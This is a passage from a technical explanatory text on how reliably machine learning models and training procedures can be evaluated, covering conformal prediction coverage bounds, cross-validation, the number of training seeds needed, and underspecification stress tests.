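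A binomial calculation gives the chance that the hospital's coverage is below 87%. Coverage falls below 87% when the hospital's threshold is lower than the 87th percentile of scores on future inputs, which happens when at most 9 of its 100 calibration patients score above that percentile. Each patient has a 13% chance of doing so, and the probability that 9 or fewer do is 14.8%.

| 90% target | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
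| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(91, 10) | Beta(901, 100) |
| Average coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.95 points |
| Chance that coverage is below 87% | 14.8% | 0.15% |
| Chance that coverage is below 90% | 45% | 48% |

If many hospitals each calibrated on 100 patients, about one in seven would have coverage below 87%, though all of them could correctly quote the 90% guarantee. With 1,000 patients each, about one in 650 would fall below 87%. But more calibration data doesn't help with the last row. The method aims for 90% on average, so nearly half of all calibrated models fall at least slightly short.

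Coverage measured on a test set varies more than this, because the test set is random too. Hulsman's formula gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points for 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test examples. A measured coverage of 88% would therefore not be unusual even if the developer did everything correctly.

The average guarantee requires only *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely, while the Beta law requires independent examples. Suppose we shuffle 101 fixed, distinct scores, use the first 100 for calibration and keep the last as the test. The scores are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But the calibration set completely determines the test score, so, as in the lottery procedure, coverage is zero for 10 calibration sets in 101 and 100% for the rest.

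Choosing between models by their errors on the calibration examples can invalidate even the average guarantee, as an exercise in the book by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. A developer should therefore compare the models on other data and calibrate only the selected one.

### Tightening the threshold

A hospital that wants at least 90% coverage from its own calibrated model can use a higher threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how much higher. If the method runs with a nominal miss rate of $\alpha'$, then for any model and any distribution of independent examples,

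$$P_D\left(1-c(D)\le\alpha'+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

This is a training-conditional guarantee, with the same nesting as a PAC bound. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\alpha$, one subtracts the square root from $\alpha$ and runs the method with the result as the nominal miss rate. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.0387, so the nominal miss rate is 6.13%. The threshold is then the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st.

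The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is convenient but wasteful. Vovk also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution. It requires the largest $l$ for which

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le l-1\big)\le\delta$$

For the same example, $l = 85$ and the threshold is the 916th smallest score. Average coverage is then 91.5%, compared with 93.9% for the Hoeffding version, so the sets can be smaller with the same guarantee.

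The difference matters more when data is scarce. With $n = 100$, the square root is 0.122, which is more than the whole 10% allowance, so the Hoeffding recipe can't produce a useful set. It needs at least 150 examples. The exact version works with 100 examples by using the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, and with as few as 29 by using the largest. For a 1% miss rate, the exact version needs at least 299 examples and Hoeffding's needs about 15,000.

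Vovk points out that this is similar to a held-out test bound. The difference is that the developer chooses the limit first and then adjusts the size of the sets to meet it.

### Methods that reuse the training data

Split conformal prediction can't use the calibration examples to train the model. Several other methods avoid this limitation by training the model many times.

*Full conformal prediction* tries every possible answer $y$ for a new input. For each one, it adds the input and $y$ to the data, retrains the model, and keeps $y$ if its score isn't unusually large compared with the others. *CV+* divides the data into $K$ groups of $m$ examples and trains $K$ models, each on all but one group. It scores each example with the model that didn't train on it, then combines the scores and the models' predictions into one interval. *Jackknife+* is CV+ with one example per group, so it trains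 $n$ models.

In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) asked which of these methods have training-conditional guarantees that hold for every training algorithm and distribution.

| Method | Limit on the average miss rate | Limit that holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of data draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split conformal, $n$ calibration examples | $\alpha$ | $\alpha+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ |
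| CV+, $K$ groups of $m$ | $2\alpha+\sqrt{2/(Km)}$ | $2\alpha+\sqrt{2\ln(K/\delta)/m}$ |
| Full conformal | $\alpha$ | None without further assumptions |
| Jackknife+ | $2\alpha$ | None without further assumptions |

For full conformal prediction and jackknife+, they proved that the worst case can really happen. Provided that no single input has a positive probability, there is always some training algorithm for which

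$$P_D\left(\text{miss rate}\ge 1-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)\ge\alpha-6\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}$$

With a million examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, at least 7.7% of data sets lead to intervals that almost never contain the correct answer. The average guarantee survives because the other data sets make up for them. (With fewer than about 38,000 examples the right-hand side is negative, so the formula proves nothing.)

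Their construction works like a clock. Each example moves the hand by an amount that depends on its input. The algorithm's prediction for an input depends on where the other examples have moved the hand, and it is absurd if the hand is in a particular tenth of the dial. For a new input, the other examples are the whole training set, so the hand is in the same place for all new inputs, and in about one data set in ten they all get absurd predictions. The prediction for a training example leaves out that example's own movement, which puts the hand somewhere else. Most training examples in such a data set therefore get sensible predictions and small scores, so the scores don't reflect the failure on new inputs.

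Bian and Barber call such an algorithm extremely unrealistic, so they also simulated ridge regression, a standard form of linear regression, with 500 training examples, a 90% target and almost no regularisation. With 125, 250 or 1,000 input variables, the miss rates of full conformal prediction and jackknife+ stayed close to 10%. With 500 variables, the same as the number of examples, the fitted model changes a great deal from one data set to the next, and their miss rates were well above 10% in a large fraction of the 200 trials. The miss rate of split conformal prediction stayed near 10% throughout, even with 250 variables, where its model was unstable because it trained on only half the data.

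CV+'s miss rate never rose much above 10% either, and at 500 variables its intervals were very conservative. Its guarantee is much weaker, because for the simulation's 20 groups of 25 examples, the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ allows a miss rate of 89%. The guarantee becomes useful only when each group contains thousands of examples.

The methods differ because their scores depend on each other in different ways. In split conformal prediction, the scores are independent once the model is fixed, so a large number of them gives a reliable estimate of how future scores are distributed. The same is true within each group of CV+. In jackknife+, every example helps to train the models that score the other examples, so all the scores can be unrepresentative of future scores at once.

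Bian and Barber suspected that the bad cases would disappear if the algorithm were *stable*, meaning that small changes to the training data barely affect its predictions. Liang and Barber (2023), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved this. They measure stability by how much the prediction for a new input changes, on average, when $m$ more examples join the training set:

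$$E\big[\,|\hat\mu_n(X)-\hat\mu_{n+m}(X)|\,\big]$$

Here $\hat\mu_n$ is the model trained on $n$ examples. If this quantity is small for a large $m$, slightly widened versions of full conformal prediction and jackknife+ have a miss rate close to $\alpha$ for most data sets.

Ridge regression meets this stability condition by design, but Liang and Barber note that most modern algorithms are too complex to analyse, and that no assumption-free test can certify stability much more reliably than guessing. Developers of neural networks therefore usually have to assume stability.

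Even for ridge regression, the guarantee improves slowly with more data. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) calculate in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* that the excess miss rate in Liang and Barber's bound shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data. They assume a stronger kind of stability, in which changing one example has a tiny effect on any prediction, and get a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the excess takes four times as much data. But their bound grows with the number of parameters, which makes it unattractive for large models.

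Split conformal prediction is the natural choice for certifying a single checkpoint, because CV+ and jackknife+ build their intervals from a collection of models, and full conformal prediction requires retraining for every new input.

### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Covariate shift* is a mild violation of this assumption, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. For example, a hospital might start admitting older patients, while patients of any given age and condition stay as long as before.

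In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to changes in how common different inputs are by weighting the calibration scores. If 80-year-olds are now three times as common as in the calibration data, their scores count three times as much. This restores the average guarantee if the developer knows the correct weights.

Coverage for one calibration set becomes less predictable, though, because a few heavily weighted examples can decide the threshold. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, show this on four public data sets, including wine ratings and the strength of concrete. They also prove a bound for the case where no input becomes more than $B$ times as common. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the miss rate of weighted split conformal prediction is at most

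$$\alpha+\left(\sqrt{2B\ln(4/\delta)}+2C\right)\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

where $n$ is again the number of calibration examples and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The first part of the margin is proportional to $B$, so keeping it the same takes $B^2$ times as much calibration data. With $B = 5$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that part alone is 47 percentage points, and it takes 25,000 examples to bring it down to 9.4. Actual coverage may be a lot better than the bound, but a developer who has to promise something would need a lot of data.

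If there is no ceiling $B$ and only the average squared weight is limited, the margin in their bound grows in proportion to $1/\delta$ instead of its logarithm, so high confidence requires a much larger margin. In practice, developers also have to estimate the weights, which adds an error that these formulas leave out.

### Groups and individual inputs

A training-conditional guarantee still averages over inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% miss rate that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and notes that both groups could be unhappy with the 5% figure.

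Calibrating separately for each group solves this problem if each group has enough examples. The Beta law then applies to each group with its own $n$. Suppose a hospital divides 1,000 calibration patients into ten groups of 100. Each group has a 14.8% chance of coverage below 87%, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one group falls below that level. When all 1,000 patients are used for a single calibration, the chance of overall coverage below 87% is only 0.15%. A developer can also calibrate separately for each true label, for example to control how often a junk-mail filter misjudges legitimate mail.

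A patient might reasonably want a stronger guarantee of 90% coverage for people exactly like them. When inputs vary continuously, no method can usefully guarantee this for every distribution. For any input $x$ and any answer $y$, the real distribution might be one in which $x$ is extremely rare but always has the answer $y$. A calibration set would almost never contain $x$, so the method can't rule this out and must include $y$ in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for numerical answers the resulting range is infinitely long with a probability of at least 90%. A rule that ignores the data and outputs every possible answer 90% of the time, and no answers otherwise, would also meet the guarantee.

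## Estimating how reliable a training procedure is

A company that retrains its model every month needs to know the procedure risk, because its customers will receive models it hasn't trained yet. Luo and Barber call estimating this risk EvaluateAlg, and estimating one fitted model's risk EvaluateModel. A modest amount of held-out data is enough for EvaluateModel, but EvaluateAlg can require dozens of times as much data as a single training run.

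### One model or 29 models

If a single model gets 29 out of 29 held-out examples right, this is enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 10%. A model with a failure rate of 10% or more would get them all right with a probability of at most $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. With 28 examples, the probability could be 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit.

The same 29 examples show much less about the procedure. A lottery procedure that returns a useless model in one run out of five has a procedure risk of 20%, but the one model tested still has an 80% chance of passing.

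Luo and Barber describe a simple test that does work for procedures. If each training set has $n$ examples, the tester divides the data into batches of $n+1$, trains a new model on $n$ examples from each batch, and tests it on the remaining example. The tests are independent, and each fails with probability equal to the procedure risk, so the tester needs 29 runs without an error, as before. But every run needs a new training set. With $n = 10{,}000$, a developer needs 10,029 examples to train and certify one model, and 290,029 to certify the procedure.

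### Why a cleverer test barely helps

Luo and Barber proved that reusing data is hardly better than training a whole model for each prediction if the tester treats the training procedure as a *black box*, without reasoning from its code. In their definition, the tester starts with $N$ examples. For each run, the tester chooses a seed and a training set of real examples, invented ones or both, then examines the resulting model. The tester can use everything learned so far to design the next run, and passes or fails the procedure after any finite number of runs.

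Luo and Barber also require the test to be valid without assumptions. Whatever the procedure and the data distribution, the chance of passing must be at most $\alpha$ if the procedure risk is $\tau$ or more. The *power* of a test is the chance that it passes a procedure whose risk really is below $\tau$. If the loss has a fixed maximum and there are infinitely many possible examples, their Theorem 2 gives

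$$\text{power}\le\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tilde\tau-R}{R^{\max}-\tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

Here $R$ is the procedure risk and $R^{\max}$ is the highest risk any model could have. The threshold $\tilde\tau=\tau\big(1+\frac{1/\alpha-1}{N}\big)$ is close to $\tau$ when $N$ is large.

A procedure that never returns a model with any errors has $R = 0$. If $R^{\max} = 1$, $\tau = 10\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound for this procedure is about $0.05/0.9^{N/n}$. A tester with twice as much data as one training set can pass it at most 6% of the time, which is little better than ignoring the data and passing 5% of procedures at random. With ten times as much data as one training set, the limit is 14%. The bound reaches 100% only when $N/n$ is about 28.4, so the simple test, which uses 29 batches, is close to the best possible.

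A sabotaged copy of the perfect procedure shows why. The copy returns the same models as the original unless its training set contains one particular "poisoned" example, in which case it returns a model that is always wrong. Since there are infinitely many possible examples, the saboteur can choose one that the tester will almost certainly never invent. That example could still occur in the real data just often enough to spoil 10% of training sets. For training sets of 10,000 examples, this happens when about one in 95,000 examples in the real data is the poisoned one.

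The sabotaged copy has a procedure risk of about 10%, so a valid test passes it at most 5% of the time. If the tester has two training sets' worth of data, that data has a $0.9^2 = 81\%$ chance of not containing the poisoned example. In that case, the tester sees what the perfect procedure would have produced. A valid test can therefore pass the perfect procedure at most $0.05/0.81 = 6.2\%$ of the time, because otherwise it would pass the sabotaged copy more than 5% of the time.

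If the loss has no maximum, as with squared error, the power can never exceed $\alpha$, however much data the tester has. This is because a large loss can be so rare that the tester will almost never see it, yet still push the average over the threshold.

Real training code is unlikely to contain such a switch, but the theorem limits what a tester can establish without knowing that the switch is absent. A tester who knows how the procedure works can overcome this limit. Luo and Barber note that the risk of a simple method such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, is relatively easy to estimate, but few modern algorithms are that simple.

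A developer can also raise $N/n$ by training on less data, but this usually makes the models worse. Someone with 290,029 examples could certify a procedure that trains on 10,000, but would probably prefer to deploy a model trained on nearly all of them. Comparing two procedures is no easier, since Luo and Barber prove a very similar bound for tests of which procedure is better on average.

### When stability helps

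A natural response is to assume that the procedure is stable, so that no single example can do much damage. Luo and Barber measure stability by how much the loss on a new input changes, on average, when the developer removes one training example:

$$\beta_1=\max_j E\Big[\big|\ell(\hat f_n(X),Y)-\ell(\hat f_n^{-j}(X),Y)\big|\Big]$$

The model $\hat f_n^{-j}$ comes from the same training set without example $j$, with the same seed. For a procedure that doesn't use a random seed, they show that

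$$E\Big[\big|R_P(\hat f_n)-R_{P,n}(A)\big|\Big]\le 2n\beta_1$$

The factor $n$ appears because two training sets can differ in all $n$ examples, and the small effects of these differences can add up. If $\beta_1$ is $1/(100n)$, the risk of a fitted model differs from the procedure risk by at most 2 percentage points on average. The tester can then train one model, test it on held-out data, and use the result to estimate the procedure risk as well.

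This works only because nearly all runs return equally good models. Luo and Barber's Theorem 4 shows that if testers can assume only a weaker limit on $\beta_1$, such as $2/n$ for a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on power is identical to the bound with no stability assumption. The sabotaged copy shows how this can happen. It is well within the limit even though one run in ten is worthless, because removing one example changes its model only if that example is the only poisoned one in the training set, which has a probability of about $0.1/n$.

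As Liang and Barber noted, a tester can't reliably check for stability. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) proved limits on such tests. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the analysis to testers with a limited training budget, and finds the problem hard even when the tester knows the formula of every fitted model.

### What cross-validation estimates

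Few developers can spare 29 training sets, so they often reuse one. In *cross-validation*, as in CV+, they train several models, each on all but one part of the data. They test each model on the part left out of its training and average the error rates. Usually they then train a final model on all the data and report this average as its error rate.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed that this figure can carry very little information about the final model. They studied linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. In this setting, cross-validation estimates the average risk over training sets more accurately than it estimates the risk of the final model. Once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation figure is statistically independent of the final model's risk.

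The proof uses the classical fact that, in least squares, the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals (the differences between the actual and fitted answers). The final model's risk depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation figure depends only on the residuals. So if two laboratories measured the same inputs and got different noise in their answers, each could estimate its own model's risk as well from the other's cross-validation as from its own.

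If a model has few parameters and plenty of training examples, its risk is so close to the procedure risk that one estimate can be used for both. The difference matters when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. Bates and colleagues show that the same problem affects the bootstrap and the common practice of splitting the data once, testing the model, and then retraining on all the data. Developers can avoid the problem by deploying the tested model without retraining it.

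Developers often compute confidence intervals from cross-validation as if the errors on all the examples were independent, but each example helps to train the models that predict the others. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single round of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues instead repeat cross-validation within many subsets of the data, which gave roughly correct intervals in many of their examples. They built these intervals for the final model's risk because they didn't know how to construct similar ones for the procedure risk, which cross-validation estimates better.

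Cross-validation also trains models on slightly less data than the final model gets. Dietterich points out that developers therefore assume performance changes smoothly with training set size. They can check this assumption on smaller sets but not at the full size. It holds in most applications, though there are known exceptions.

Dietterich was mainly concerned with comparing two learning algorithms. A test that trains each algorithm only once can't measure how much the results depend on the training set or the seed. One such test is McNemar's test, which counts the examples that only one of the two models gets wrong. Dietterich recommended it only for algorithms that are impractical to run more than once. For algorithms that can be run ten times, he recommended splitting the data in half five times and training on each half in turn.

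Researchers can also make many random splits, but then they have to allow for the overlap between the training sets. If $J$ splits give differences in accuracy with a standard deviation of $s$, the usual formula for the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt J$. This goes to zero as the researcher makes more splits, even though no new data has come in. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, best known in its 2003 journal version, proposed using

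$$s\,\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

The added term doesn't shrink with more splits. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a case with 50 splits, nine training examples for every test example, and an average difference of 2.5 percentage points with a standard deviation of 4. The usual formula gives a p-value of 0.000055, while the corrected one gives 0.091. The correction can be too large or too small because it assumes that the loss on a test example doesn't depend on which training examples the model saw.

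### Redrawing only the seed

Fresh training sets are scarce, but a developer can use as many new seeds as the computing budget allows. If the training data is fixed, each new seed gives an independent draw from the models that the procedure can return on that data. The developer can then count the bad runs, defined for example as those whose model fails on more than 1% of inputs.

If none of $m$ runs is bad, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a training run is bad is at most $1-\delta^{1/m}$. This is the earlier calculation with runs in place of examples.

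| Runs, none of them bad | Share of bad runs still possible at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0.997% |

Researchers often report three or five seeds, which is too few to rule out that almost half of all runs are bad. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are bad takes 299 runs with no bad ones, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Showing at the same confidence that at most 5% are bad takes 59 runs if none is bad and 93 if one is. The developer also has to count every run, including discarded ones, and needs enough test examples to tell which runs are bad.

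*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used an ordinary procedure to train a language model with eight different seeds, and three of the runs never converged to a good model. Three failures in eight runs show only that the procedure's true failure rate is probably between 11% and 71%.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that developers publish an upper bound on the share of training runs that fail, together with the number of runs, the number that failed and the definition of failure. They looked at the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None of the documentation gave the share of runs that fail, and only three models came with results from more than one run.

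Choi and colleagues also trained 36 combinations of model and training-set size 59 times each. In one combination, a version of the language model RoBERTa-large was trained to detect made-up answers. Most of its runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 97%, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were close to guessing. The average falls between these two groups, where almost no run scored. Someone who tried five seeds would have about a one in three chance of seeing no failures. The study found that approving procedures by their mean or median score often accepts procedures that fail too frequently. More runs make the average more precise, but it still doesn't measure how often a run fails.

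All these figures depend on the data the developer kept fixed. In the same experiments, a procedure that never failed on one task failed in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task. A company that trains 59 models on this month's data has good evidence about other seeds on that data, but next month's data could still contain something that makes most runs fail.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

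Developers more often want to know whether a change to the procedure improves its average score. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of the average over $m$ runs into two parts. If each run has its own test set, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}+v}{m}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance of the models' true scores and $v$ is the noise from the choice of test items. A larger test set reduces only $v$. When $v$ is already small, a developer can get a more precise average only by training more models. If all the runs share one test set, as they usually do, more runs also can't remove the error that comes from that particular set of items.

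Their own example compares two training methods with two runs each. They wanted to show that the methods differed by less than 0.01 in AUROC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes. With two runs per method, they had about a 3% chance of showing this. Raising that chance to 80% would take twelve runs per method, even if the methods were equally good.

For detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two averages, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, use the standard formula

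$$m\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, for a 5% significance level and 90% power. With the standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points that they measured over three seeds, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They couldn't afford either. Their estimate of the standard deviation is itself very uncertain, because it comes from only three runs.

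Many published comparisons report an interval that covers noise from the test items but not from the training seed. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, show that such an interval can mislead. At one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut their error rate from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. When they retrained with three other seeds, the average error rates for the two sizes were 3.97% and 4.03%.

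Comparing how often two procedures succeed takes even more runs, because each run is recorded only as a success or a failure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of game-playing network and calculates that it would take 93 seeds to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that learn the task. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take 369.

### Runs and episodes in reinforcement learning

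In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. Results vary between training runs and also between *episodes* (separate attempts at the task) of one finished policy, for example because a game starts differently each time. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures these two kinds of variation separately, along with fluctuations within a single training run.

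For each, they measure both the spread and the bad tail. The spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the tail they use *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=E\big[X\mid X\le q_\alpha\big]$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the score that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

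With a failure rate of 10% instead of 1%, the scattered and lottery procedures both have an interquartile range of zero across runs. But the worst tenth of runs have a success rate of 90% under the scattered procedure and zero under the lottery procedure. Across episodes of one finished policy, only the scattered policy's results vary, because it fails in a tenth of episodes while a lottery policy either always succeeds or always fails.

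Chan and colleagues applied their measures to five algorithms for controlling simulated bodies and four for playing Atari games, and found that the algorithms with the best median scores weren't always the most reliable. Measuring the tail takes many runs, though, because with ten runs the worst tenth is a single run.

Comparisons in reinforcement learning have often used far too few runs to estimate even an average reliably. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2021 work by Agarwal and colleagues on Atari 100k, a set of video games with limited time to learn. With five runs per game, comparing average scores would show a nonexistent improvement more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons of typical runs steadier, but it is the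 wrong figure for someone who must rely on a single run, because a procedure that fails completely in one run out of five can have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails.

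## Testing whether equally accurate models fail differently

Most of the tests in the last section evaluate a training run by how its model does on held-out data. But two models that do equally well on that data can behave very differently in a new hospital, with a new camera or with speakers who have another accent. The developer can't predict this from the models' test results or from a low procedure risk, because both concern only performance on the distribution that the test data came from.

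### Underspecified procedures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other inputs. The procedure may be able to produce a model that works in the new hospital, but it doesn't favour that model over the others, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

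Models can also fail on new inputs for reasons unrelated to the seed. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in both the training and test photographs, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Every run therefore learns to use the ink, and every model does badly on photographs without it. Retraining with a new seed won't fix this *structural* failure, but finding it in one model shows that all of them have it.

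A task is underspecified when the training data contains enough information for a good model but doesn't favour it over a bad one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs that nearly always show birds in nature and cars in cities. A model can label these from the object or from the background. Both methods work on held-out photographs, but only the first works on a photograph of a bird in a street.

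In the grid of models and inputs, held-out data comes from the columns that are common in the training distribution. Changing the hospital or camera adds new columns. In a structural failure, every model gets most of the new inputs wrong, so these columns contain mostly 1s in every row. If the training procedure is underspecified, models with the same average error on the old inputs have different average errors on the new ones.

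### Two epidemics that start the same way

An epidemic model with only two unknowns shows how this happens. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $S$ the number of people who can still catch the disease and $I$ the number who are infectious. Each infectious person passes the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and recovers after $D$ days on average, so

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

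Early in the epidemic almost nobody has had the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate $\beta-1/D$ from case counts in this period, but not $\beta$ or $1/D$ separately.

Suppose cases in a city of a million people grow by 10% a day. A disease that lasts $D=2$ days with $\beta=0.6$ and one that lasts $D=20$ days with $\beta=0.15$ fit this growth equally well. In this model, the share of people who are infectious at the peak is $1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$. The short disease therefore peaks at about 15,000 infectious people and the long one at about 300,000.

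D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted the two unknowns to the early cases with gradient descent, the same kind of method that trains neural networks. The result depended on the starting value of $D$, and fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The equations were exactly right, so a wrong model can't explain the difference. More case counts from the same early period wouldn't have helped much. Real forecasters address the problem by using other kinds of information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

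Neural networks often have the same kind of freedom because they have more weights than training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. As the network and the data grow, any two random draws of these weights lead to the same error on familiar inputs. But each network has a small input shift, determined by its random seed, that roughly triples its error and barely affects a network with different starting weights.

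### The retraining test

To look for underspecification in real procedures, D'Amour and colleagues use a test that any developer with enough computing power can copy:

1. Train several models, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that they do almost equally well on held-out data.
3. Give all of them the same *stress tests*, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data doesn't reveal.
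4. Check whether the models' stress-test results differ by a lot, whether held-out performance predicts the differences, and whether the differences are systematic.

A stress test can compare a model's performance across groups within the ordinary test data, such as patients with different skin types. It can use data from a different source, such as a new camera. Or it can change one detail of an input, such as replacing "man" with "woman" in a sentence, and check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

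The spread in stress-test results is large or small only relative to the spread on held-out data or the differences between other kinds of model. If held-out performance predicts the stress-test results, the models weren't equally accurate in step 2, and the developer can pick the most accurate one. The last check is needed because identical models can score differently by chance on a small stress test.

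The changes in step 1 can be tiny. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and kept the rest of the run the same. After long training, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with completely different seeds.

A large spread shows that a procedure is underspecified, but a small spread doesn't rule out underspecification. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that also changing the optimizer, batch size or learning rate would produce many more.

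### What the first stress tests found

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common model, with different seeds, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from 300 million other images. The BiT copies all started from the same checkpoint and differed in the seed and the starting weights for the last stage of training. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, and artificially damaged versions of the ImageNet test images.

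| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between runs) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
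| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50 models trained with different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy on pixelated images typically ranged from 15% to 25%. Accuracy on ordinary images didn't predict which models would do better on pixelated ones. Average accuracy also fell sharply on pixelated images, so most of the drop was common to all the runs, and no seed produced a model that handled these images well.

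On ObjectNet, the accuracies differed by only 0.2 points, but two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on ImageNet. The higher error rate on ObjectNet can explain this gap, because models that are wrong more often have more opportunities to disagree, and disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both data sets. A permutation test gives better evidence. It compares the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if the models' errors were distributed among them at random. The observed spread was larger than that on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on ImageNet (p = 0.20).

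Two of the other experiments used medical models intended for real clinics. One detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random weights at the start of the last training stage, then tested them on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions' AUROC varied more on this camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera. The researchers also checked the calibration of two versions, which is how closely the predicted probability of disease matches how often patients have it. The two versions had nearly the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

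The evidence from the other medical model, which recognises skin conditions, is much weaker. Accuracy varied more between ten versions within some skin types than it did overall, but accuracy figures for small groups are also noisier. In permutation tests, the excess variation was consistent with noise for three of the four skin types (p = 0.29, 0.42 and 0.54), and the fourth gave p = 0.03. Even if the versions were all alike, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

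The language experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch with five seeds, then trained each resulting model further on specific tasks, using 20 seeds per task, for a total of 100 models per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. To test whether it relied on stereotypes, they measured how much closer it rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They correlated these gaps with the share of women who work in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all of them were about equally good at the task.

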